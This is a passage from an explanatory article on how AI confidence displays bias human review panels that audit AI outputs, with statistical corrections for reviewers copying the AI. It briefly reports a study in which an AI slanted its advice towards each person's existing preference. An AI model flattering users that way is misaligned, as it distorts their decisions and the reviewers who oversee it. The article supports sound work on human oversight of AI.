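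The experiment also offers some support for treating a reviewer's evidence as independent of the AI's. When people could not see the AI's assessments, their own assessments were only weakly correlated with the AI's (0.13 among true statements and 0.20 among false ones). The correlation would probably be higher for flagged outputs that contain a common misconception.

Better AIs could make the loss of effort more common. Agarwal and colleagues later ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, on a sample of the same statements. With web search it was right on 86.4% of them, compared with 73.3% for GPT-4o, and it was very unsure about far fewer statements. A reviewer who puts in less effort when the AI is confident would therefore do so on more of her work.

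### What the screen shows

A review screen can display more than the AI's confidence. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) compared several displays at Google DeepMind. They built an AI that checks facts in sentences written by Google's Gemini model. The checker was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, while people working alone were right 75.1% of the time.

Jain and colleagues let the AI decide the sentences on which it was confident and left people the 280 on which its confidence was 62% or lower. The AI was right on only 60.5% of those. One group of participants judged them without help and was right 69.3% of the time. Nine other groups, with about 72 people in each, saw different parts of the AI's work. These were the main results:

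| What participants saw | Overall accuracy | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results and quoted evidence | Rose to 73.3% | No clear change |
| The AI's judgment alone | No clear change | No clear change |
| The AI's judgment and confidence | No clear change | Fell |
| Evidence, reasoning, judgment and confidence | No clear change | Fell |
| Two opposing arguments by the AI | No clear change | No clear change |

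On sentences the AI got right, the fullest display raised participants' accuracy from 71% to 84%. But it also led them to follow the AI's mistakes, which cancelled the gain. Quoted evidence helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong, perhaps because people could still draw their own conclusions from it.

It is less clear that the confidence number itself did harm. When the AI was wrong, the drop in accuracy was only just significant for judgment with confidence (p = 0.042) and narrowly missed significance for judgment alone, which is weak evidence of a difference between the two displays. The screen also labelled the AI's confidence as low when it was low, but this warning was not enough to stop people from following its errors.

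Jain and colleagues later repeated part of the experiment with the same pool of people, who by then had more practice. Working alone, they now judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly. The quoted evidence no longer made a detectable difference, and the fullest display reduced the odds of a correct answer by about 27%. Professional reviewers are probably more like these practised participants than the earlier ones, so a display that helps new reviewers should be tested again before it becomes permanent.

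These experiments measured accuracy, so they show how displays affect votes but not how they affect type-2 sensitivity. They still matter for vote weights because if a reviewer follows the AI's judgment, her vote reflects more of the AI's evidence and less of her own. A d' measured without the display will then not describe her sensitivity when she uses it.

Whether seeing the AI's confidence helps people also depends on how good the AI is. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (2023), Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers had 135 people classify blurred pictures, first alone and then with advice from one of three AIs. Some saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw its confidence, shown as shades of green.

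| AI | Effect of showing confidence on the odds of a correct final answer | Effect on the odds of changing one's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than people | −23% | +56% |
| About as accurate as people | No clear effect | +41% |
| More accurate than people | +14% | −30% |

With the least accurate of the three AIs, people changed their answers more often and ended up with worse ones. That AI's confidence was also the most poorly calibrated, so Tejeda Lemus and colleagues could not tell whether low accuracy or poor calibration caused this.

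In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people logic puzzles along with advice from an AI, and varied whether the AI's stated confidence was well calibrated. Calibrated confidence improved participants' accuracy by 20% (95% confidence interval 18% to 23%). Miscalibrated confidence improved it by only 2%, which could be due to chance. Participants tended to accept wrong advice when the AI stated high confidence, and they were more likely to reject miscalibrated advice given with low confidence, even if it was correct.

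Participants also found the AI more useful when it stated high confidence, so their satisfaction is a poor test of whether the confidence display works. Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025) warn in *Metacognitive sensitivity* that high AI confidence can raise people's trust even when the AI is inaccurate.

Jain and colleagues' AI was also fairly well calibrated, yet its confidence did not help their participants, probably because they saw only sentences on which the AI was unsure. Its stated confidence therefore varied too little for them to judge when to trust it. An audit that sends reviewers only the AI's doubtful cases would have the same problem. In a pool with a wide range of AI confidence, the stated confidence would be more informative, but reviewers would also have more variation to copy into their own confidence ratings.

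### Type-2 sensitivity with and without AI help

Several studies have examined how AI help affects people's knowledge of their own performance, but most measured calibration, or how closely confidence matches accuracy. In *Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration*, people made diagnostic decisions with different kinds of support or none. Those without help were the best calibrated. People became overconfident when the AI supported their judgment, and underconfident when it supported both their memory and their judgment. A panel that knew what support each reviewer had could correct either bias by rescaling the reviewer's stated confidence.

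In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) studied type-2 sensitivity directly. In their first study, 246 people used ChatGPT to help solve 20 logic problems from a law school admission test, and rated their confidence in each answer. They solved about 13, three more than an earlier sample without AI, but overestimated their score by four. People who knew more about how AI works were more confident and judged their own performance less accurately.

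According to PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, the participants also had low type-2 sensitivity, meaning their confidence was high whether they were right or wrong. We would expect this if their confidence came from ChatGPT's fluent explanations, which can sound equally convincing in both cases. But this doesn't prove that the AI lowered their sensitivity, since difficult logic problems might produce the same result without AI. A second study of 452 people included a group without AI and paid participants for judging their own performance accurately, and AI users still overestimated their scores.

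In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) found that practising with an AI had no detectable effect on people's type-2 sensitivity once they worked without it. The 704 participants practised adding, multiplying and dividing fractions, most of them with an AI assistant that gave answers on request. All then took a six-question test without help and rated their confidence in each answer. The average type-2 AUC was 0.75 for people who had practised without AI and 0.70 for those who had used the ordinary assistant. It was between 0.72 and 0.76 for three other groups, whose assistant came with feedback on how they used it, a reward for relying on it less, or both. The differences among the five groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.66).

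This null result doesn't rule out a fairly large effect. The difference between 0.75 and 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.05, so the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 0.14 to a gain of 0.04. The type-2 AUCs of the two ideal reviewers with d' values of 1 and 2 differed by 0.12. Maier and colleagues also had to exclude 303 participants who got every question right or every question wrong, because type-2 AUC needs both correct and incorrect answers. Participants took the test after the AI was gone, so the result is only weak evidence about a reviewer who can see the AI's confidence while she rates her own.

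## Shared AI influence and how to correct the weights for it

Panel members usually all see the same screen, so the AI's stated confidence probably influences them all in the same way. Their votes then partly repeat one another, and adding up the vote weights gives the wrong total even if each weight is correct for its reviewer.

### Why weights add up only for independent votes

A panel reaches a verdict by comparing how probable its set of votes would be if the output were faulty with how probable it would be if the output were sound. The panel can multiply the probabilities of the individual votes, and so add their weights, if the votes are conditionally independent. This means that among faulty outputs, knowing Ada's vote does not help predict Ben's, and the same is true among sound outputs. Reviewers can meet this condition and still agree often, because they are all responding to whether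 the output is faulty.

*Information-sharing and aggregation models for interacting minds* (Migdał, Raczaszek-Leonardi and colleagues, 2011) works out the case of independent errors for groups of any size. In its models, n equally able people who share their evidence have √n times the sensitivity of one person. A large group that only votes reaches about 80% of that sensitivity.

Correlated evidence reduces the gain. Robert Sorkin, whose work with Woods on alarms and operators came up earlier, later derived the result for groups with other colleagues. Suppose n reviewers have the same d', and the evidence of any two of them has a correlation of r among outputs with the same true status. Averaging their evidence leaves the peaks of the two bell curves d' apart, but it shrinks the variance from 1 to (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Dividing the distance by the new standard deviation gives

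panel d' = d' × √[n / (1 + (n − 1)r)]

For reviewers with a d' of 1, the panel's d' is:

| Number of reviewers | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 2.24 | 1.58 | 1.29 |
| 20 | 4.47 | 1.86 | 1.38 |
| Upper limit | None | 2.00 | 1.41 |

At a correlation of 0.25, five reviewers judge about 79% of outputs correctly instead of 87%, and no panel of any size has a d' above 2.

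The correct total also changes. For equally able reviewers whose confidence uses all their evidence, it is the ordinary sum of weights divided by 1 + (n − 1)r. This divisor is positive, so it doesn't change the sign of the sum. When half the outputs are faulty and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the verdict depends only on that sign, so a panel that ignores the correlation still reaches the right verdicts but is too confident in them.

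In other pools the verdicts can change, because the correction shrinks the vote weights but not the base-rate and cost constants. For the unfiltered cardiology claims, the base-rate constant was −2.94, and three confident "faulty" votes from ideal reviewers with a d' of 1 outweighed it with a total of 4.59. If the reviewers' evidence has a correlation of 0.5, dividing by 2 leaves 2.30, and an exact calculation for two confidence levels gives about 2.6. Both totals are too small to outweigh the constant, so the panel should accept the claim.

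### Three reviewers who repeat one AI

Shared AI influence is most extreme when reviewers copy the AI. Suppose a perfectly calibrated AI shows 90% confidence that an output is faulty, and three reviewers all vote "faulty" and report the AI's number as their own. In a confidence-weighted majority vote, each vote has a weight of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. The total is 6.59, which would correspond to a 99.9% probability that the output is faulty if the votes were independent. Because all three votes repeat the AI's estimate, the true probability is still 90%, and one in ten such verdicts is wrong rather than the one in 730 implied by the total.

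Three quarters of these outputs are faulty, and part of the excess comes from counting this base rate three times. Correcting for that lowers the total to 4.39, or 98.8%, which is still far too high.

The problem does not show up in individual type-2 scores. Each copier still has the type-2 AUC of 0.70 that a single copier had earlier. Three reviewers who rated their confidence on independent evidence could each have the same hit rate, type-2 AUC and calibration as the copiers, but when all three reported high confidence, the output would be faulty 98.8% of the time. The two panels would differ only in how often all three confidence ratings match, which is on every output for the copiers and on about 34% of outputs for the independent reviewers.

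Copying also breaks methods that estimate reviewers' accuracy from how often they agree, such as Dawid and Skene's. The three copiers agree perfectly but have a d' of zero, although *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a paper on combining human and machine decisions, describes agreement as a useful stand-in for accuracy.

### How alike AI makes people

*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) describes a setting close to an audit. Their company generates short video adverts, and AI judges flag scenes with faults such as a product with the wrong shape or garbled text on its label. Reviewers see each finding, accept or reject it with one click, and add problems the judges missed. Two reviewers also checked 60 of the adverts with the findings hidden.

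| | Scenes marked "product wrong" | Agreement (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Findings hidden | First reviewer 33%, second reviewer 19% | 0.17 |
| Findings shown | Second reviewer 59%, other reviewers 64% | 0.61 |

Marking rates were much closer with the findings on screen, but the table does not show the same two people converging. The first reviewer never worked with the findings shown, and the 0.61 comes from a larger set of adverts that three people each reviewed. Only the second reviewer worked both ways, marking 57% of the scenes in the 60 adverts with the findings and, two weeks later, 19% without them.

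The reviewers agreed mostly on product problems that the AI had flagged. Only one of the reviewers who saw the scene marked the problem in 26 of the 29 cases the AI had not flagged, compared with 30 of the 260 cases it had flagged.

Some of this agreement may reflect better detection. Without the findings, the second reviewer's marking rate fell from 25% in the first third of the session to 12% in the last, but with them it held up, so the findings may have prevented lapses of attention. Some of the agreement may also be copying, since reviewers accepted 75% of the AI's product findings, whereas only 26 of its 56 flags were right on a separate set of scenes that people had labelled without seeing the flags. The reviewed adverts probably contained more defects than that set, and Agarwaal and colleagues say they cannot tell how many of the extra marks were correct. The study shows that a shared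 display can make reviewers agree much more, but with only six reviewers, two of them in the hidden condition, it is a poor guide to the size of the effect elsewhere.

A group can perform worse when its members' choices become more similar, even if each member becomes more accurate. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021), in *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?*, found that AI advice made individuals more accurate but also made their choices converge. The advised people lost "unique human knowledge", meaning what people know and the AI does not. In simulations based on the experimental data, groups of AI-advised people were far less effective than groups without AI.

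The panel formula shows how this can happen. If advice raises each reviewer's d' from 1 to 1.3 but also raises the correlation between reviewers from 0 to 0.5, each reviewer improves individually, but the d' of a panel of five falls from 2.24 to 1.68.

Convergence can also come with higher confidence. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI advice made people's choices more alike, even though the AI slanted its advice towards what each person already favoured, which by itself would have pushed their choices apart. Participants also grew more confident, including on questions of taste with no correct answer. A confidence-weighted panel would overcount such votes, both because they repeat one another and because the reviewers are overconfident.

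Fügener and colleagues found that personalising the AI's advice preserved both individual and group performance. An auditor might similarly give each reviewer a different AI, but different AIs may make the same mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models from different companies to forecast 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors.

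That figure overstates the dependence that matters to a panel, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Models that each forecast 30% or 70% at random, on questions where half the answers were "yes", would still have errors that correlate at 0.86. All three models did overestimate the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points, so they shared at least that bias. An auditor would have to measure the correlation separately for faulty and sound outputs to learn whether using different AIs helps.

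Spiro also looked for AI influence on Metaculus, a forecasting website, and found none. On 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared, the crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' answers no more than the eventual outcomes would explain. This is weak evidence of independence, because the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size, the later forecasts could date from as little as two months after the launch, and Metaculus forecasters were far more accurate than the models. Reviewers who see the AI's confidence on every screen are also much more exposed to AI than those forecasters were.

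### Five corrections

| Correction | What it removes | What it leaves | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record votes before the AI's confidence appears | Copying on the output at hand | Drift in average confidence | None at first, more if confidence drifts |
| Show evidence without a verdict | A number and a verdict to copy | Mistakes that the shared evidence causes | About 100 per reviewer for each new display |
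| Estimate weights at each level of AI confidence | Double counting of the AI's evidence | Mistakes that reviewers share for other reasons | About 100 per reviewer per level |
| Randomise the confidence shown on test items | Uncertainty about how much each reviewer copies | Copying that varies from output to output | About 100 per reviewer |
| Fit a correlation between reviewers | Excess certainty from shared mistakes of any origin | Outputs on which the correlation is unusually high | About 100 that all reviewers judge |

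These numbers are enough for rough estimates of votes and average confidence. Estimating each reviewer's M-ratio takes several times as many items, so a panel that makes these corrections will usually have to use one M-ratio for everyone.

### Recording votes first

If a reviewer records her vote and confidence before seeing the AI's confidence in an output, and the panel uses only those first answers, the AI's confidence in that output cannot affect her weight.

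Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested how much accuracy such independence is worth. In their rule, one person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, the answer stands, and if not, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. The result is always what a simple majority of two people and the AI would give, but the second person is needed in only 22% to 49% of cases. If each person is right with probability p and the AI with probability q, and all errors are independent, the rule is right with probability

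pq + p²(1 − q) + (1 − p)qp

Berger and colleagues applied the rule to existing data on ten tasks, including skin cancer diagnosis and the detection of fake videos, with over 41,000 decisions. Usually, a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. The rule outperformed that arrangement on all ten tasks, by 4.45 percentage points overall. People who saw advice they disagreed with adopted it 34% of the time when it was right and 20% when it was wrong. Those rates imply that people were poor at telling good advice from bad (d' = 0.43) and strongly reluctant to take either (c = 0.63).

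However, the rule did 12 points worse than advised people on the cases that the AI got wrong, because people's errors were correlated with the AI's. When the first person was wrong and the AI was right, the second person was right 71% of the time. When the first person was right and the AI was wrong, the second person was right only 47% of the time. If people and the AI made errors independently, these two figures would be equal. None of these people had seen the AI's answer, so people and the AI must have found some of the same cases misleading. Hiding the AI's answer therefore removes only the dependence that comes from seeing it.

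The rule also suits an unfiltered pool better than a flagged one. The AI's verdict on every flagged output is "faulty", which was right for only 47% of the flagged cardiology claims. With reviewers who are right 69% of the time, the formula gives an accuracy of 67.7%, slightly worse than a single reviewer. Flagging already raises the base rate, so a panel that includes the base-rate constant should not also count the flag as an AI vote. Only differences in the AI's confidence between flagged outputs add new information.

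Having reviewers vote before they see the AI's confidence does not undo what they have learned from earlier outputs. Participants in the experiment by Li and colleagues stated their confidence before they saw the AI's, and their average confidence still drifted towards the AI's. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), people who constantly received an algorithm's risk assessments came to imitate them even in their initial predictions. When the algorithm gave advice only about a third of the time, people imitated it less and kept more of their own way of judging. An audit could likewise show reviewers the AI's confidence on only a minority of outputs, or on none.

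An auditor can detect a drift in a reviewer's average confidence from ordinary outputs, without using test items. If the average moves from 72% to 80%, the auditor then needs fresh test items to find out whether the reviewer's accuracy has changed with it.

### Showing evidence without a verdict

Reviewers who need help from the AI can see its search results and quotations without its conclusion. In the DeepMind experiments, this display helped inexperienced people when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong, but the benefit disappeared with practice.

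The value of a panel also depends on whether extra votes still add information when everyone has read the same quotations. Jain and colleagues collected about five such votes on each of the 280 sentences that were hardest for the AI. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority vote was right 84.5% of the time. With the same individual accuracy, a majority of five independent people would have been right 90% of the time and a majority of three 84.5%, so the five or so votes were worth about three independent ones.

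The quotations may not have caused the shortfall. On the full set of 1,918 sentences, people without any help were also right 75.1% of the time, and taking the majority of about five votes raised this to only 80.6%. The two sets of sentences differ, but the comparison suggests that people share many mistakes even without AI help, and that a second opinion is still useful when everyone sees the same evidence. It could still be worthless for a particular output if the AI quotes a misleading passage to everyone.

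Each new display requires new measurements, because a reviewer's d' and criterion may differ with and without the quotations. The measurements also become outdated as she gains experience.

### Counting the AI's evidence once

If reviewers do see the AI's confidence, the panel can treat it as a separate piece of evidence and ask what each vote adds to it. Let a be the confidence that the AI displayed. The corrected total has three parts:

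b + A + [w₁(a) + w₂(a) + … + wₙ(a)]

The base-rate constant b is ln(share faulty / share sound), and A is the AI's own evidence, ln[P(a | faulty) / P(a | sound)]. Each w(a) is a reviewer's two-term weight, calculated only from outputs on which the AI displayed a. The panel adds the cost constant as before. The sum is valid only if votes are independent given both the truth and the AI's display, so votes can be correlated to any degree through the display.

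In the example with three copiers, b is ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10. The AI shows 90% on 60% of faulty outputs and 20% of sound ones, so A is ln(0.6/0.2) = 1.10. When the AI shows 90%, every copier votes "faulty" with high confidence whether the output is faulty or sound, so each copier's weight is ln(1/1) = 0. The total is 1.10 + 1.10 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 2.20, which corresponds to a 90% probability that the output is faulty. When the AI shows 60%, the same steps give a total of 0.41, or 60%.

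The correction can also reverse verdicts. Suppose three reviewers vote on their own independent evidence, with a d' of 1 and a c of 0, and take only their confidence from the AI. Each reports high confidence when the AI's number supports her vote and low confidence otherwise. When the AI shows 90%, the probabilities that the output is faulty are:

| Votes | With weights that ignore the display | With the corrected total |
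|---|---|---|
| Three "faulty" | 99.9% | 99% |
| One "faulty", two "sound" | 97% | 80% |
| Three "sound" | 88% | 44% |

With the uncorrected weights, the verdict is "faulty" even when every reviewer votes "sound". A low-confidence "sound" vote has a weight of +0.29 because it reveals that the AI shows 90%, so the panel counts the AI's evidence again with every such vote. The corrected total gives each "sound" vote its proper weight of −0.81.

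Using separate weights for different levels of AI confidence also accounts for changes in reviewers' effort. Agarwal and colleagues found that people checked less when the AI was confident, so a reviewer's vote may deserve less weight when the AI is 90% confident than when it is 60% confident.

The sum b + A is easy to estimate because it is the log odds of the share of faulty outputs at that display level. Every resolved output counts towards it, whoever reviewed it. With 100 outputs at the 90% level, the share has a standard error of three percentage points. If the AI is miscalibrated, the panel uses the actual share instead of the displayed number.

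Estimating the reviewers' weights takes much more data. With 50 faulty and 50 sound test items at one display level, a vote term of 0.81 has a standard error of about 0.23. At that rate, three levels require 300 items per reviewer. Sound outputs that the AI rated 90% are also scarce, and finding 50 of them would require resolving about 500 outputs at that level. Most audits can probably collect enough items for at most two broad levels of AI confidence.

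### Randomising the displayed confidence

An auditor can measure copying directly by randomly choosing whether a test item shows the AI's confidence as 60% or 90%. Any average difference in the reviewers' answers must then come from the display. The auditor converts each answer into the reviewer's log odds that the item is faulty, which are negative for a "sound" vote. Going from 60% to 90% raises the AI's log odds by 1.79. If a reviewer's log odds rise by 0.6 on average, she passes on 0.6/1.79 = 0.34 of the AI's evidence.

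Call this share λ, and let L be the log odds she states on an ordinary output. Her own evidence is roughly

L − b − λA

The panel can use this correction in place of w(a) if a reviewer's stated confidence is otherwise well calibrated. When the AI shows 90%, a pure copier has an L of 2.20 and a λ of 1, so her own evidence is 2.20 − 1.10 − 1.10 = 0 and the total stays at 90%. If three reviewers with a λ of 0.34 all state 85%, each contributes 0.26 of her own evidence and the corrected total is 95%, whereas adding their stated log odds would give 99.5%.

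A reviewer with a λ of 1 may be lazy or careful, because a careful reviewer who combines the AI's evidence perfectly with her own also passes on all of the AI's evidence. The subtraction is correct for both, since it leaves the careful reviewer's own evidence in place. It works less well for a reviewer who copies the AI only when she is unsure, because her λ changes from output to output.

If a reviewer's stated log odds vary between items with a standard deviation of 1.5, 100 test items give her λ a standard error of about 0.17. Averaging ten reviewers reduces this to about 0.05, so it is sensible to start with one λ for all reviewers. Showing false confidence numbers is harmless on test items, because their status is already known, but would be risky on ordinary outputs. For those, the auditor can instead hide the AI's confidence at random, as Agarwal and colleagues did. This measures the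 effect of showing it without using any test items. The auditor should not also use items with random numbers to estimate w(a), because outputs that the AI really rates at 90% may be easier or harder than the rest.

### Fitting the correlation that remains

Reviewers with the same training and guideline will share some mistakes whatever the AI display shows. The panel can allow for these by dividing the sum of the reviewers' weights by 1 + (n − 1)r, where r is now the correlation that remains among outputs with the same status and the same AI display. The panel does not divide the terms b and A.

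In the last row of the earlier table, three "sound" votes added up to −2.42 and just outweighed the AI. If the reviewers' own evidence has a correlation of 0.25, the division shrinks this total to −1.61, and the probability that the output is faulty rises from 44% to 64%. An exact calculation for votes without ratings gives 59%. The division is an approximation here, but it leads to the same verdict as the exact calculation, that the output is more likely faulty than sound.

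A panel that never recorded what the AI displayed can still use this correction alone. The three copiers have a correlation of 1, so the divisor is 3. Their two-term weights of 1.10 each then add up to 1.10 in total, and adding the base rate gives 90% again. Using this correction alone fails for reviewers who copy only the AI's confidence, because their votes and their ratings have different correlations.

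To estimate r, the auditor needs test items that every reviewer judges, which are also the best way to compare the reviewers' M-ratios. With 100 such items, a correlation of 0.25 between two reviewers has a standard error of about 0.09. For a panel of five, the divisor is then between 1.6 and 2.4, and the panel's d' is between about 1.5 and 1.7. This estimate of r describes an average output, and the correlation may be far higher on claims that repeat a common misconception. The auditor should therefore include known examples of such claims among the shared items and check how often the whole panel gets them wrong.
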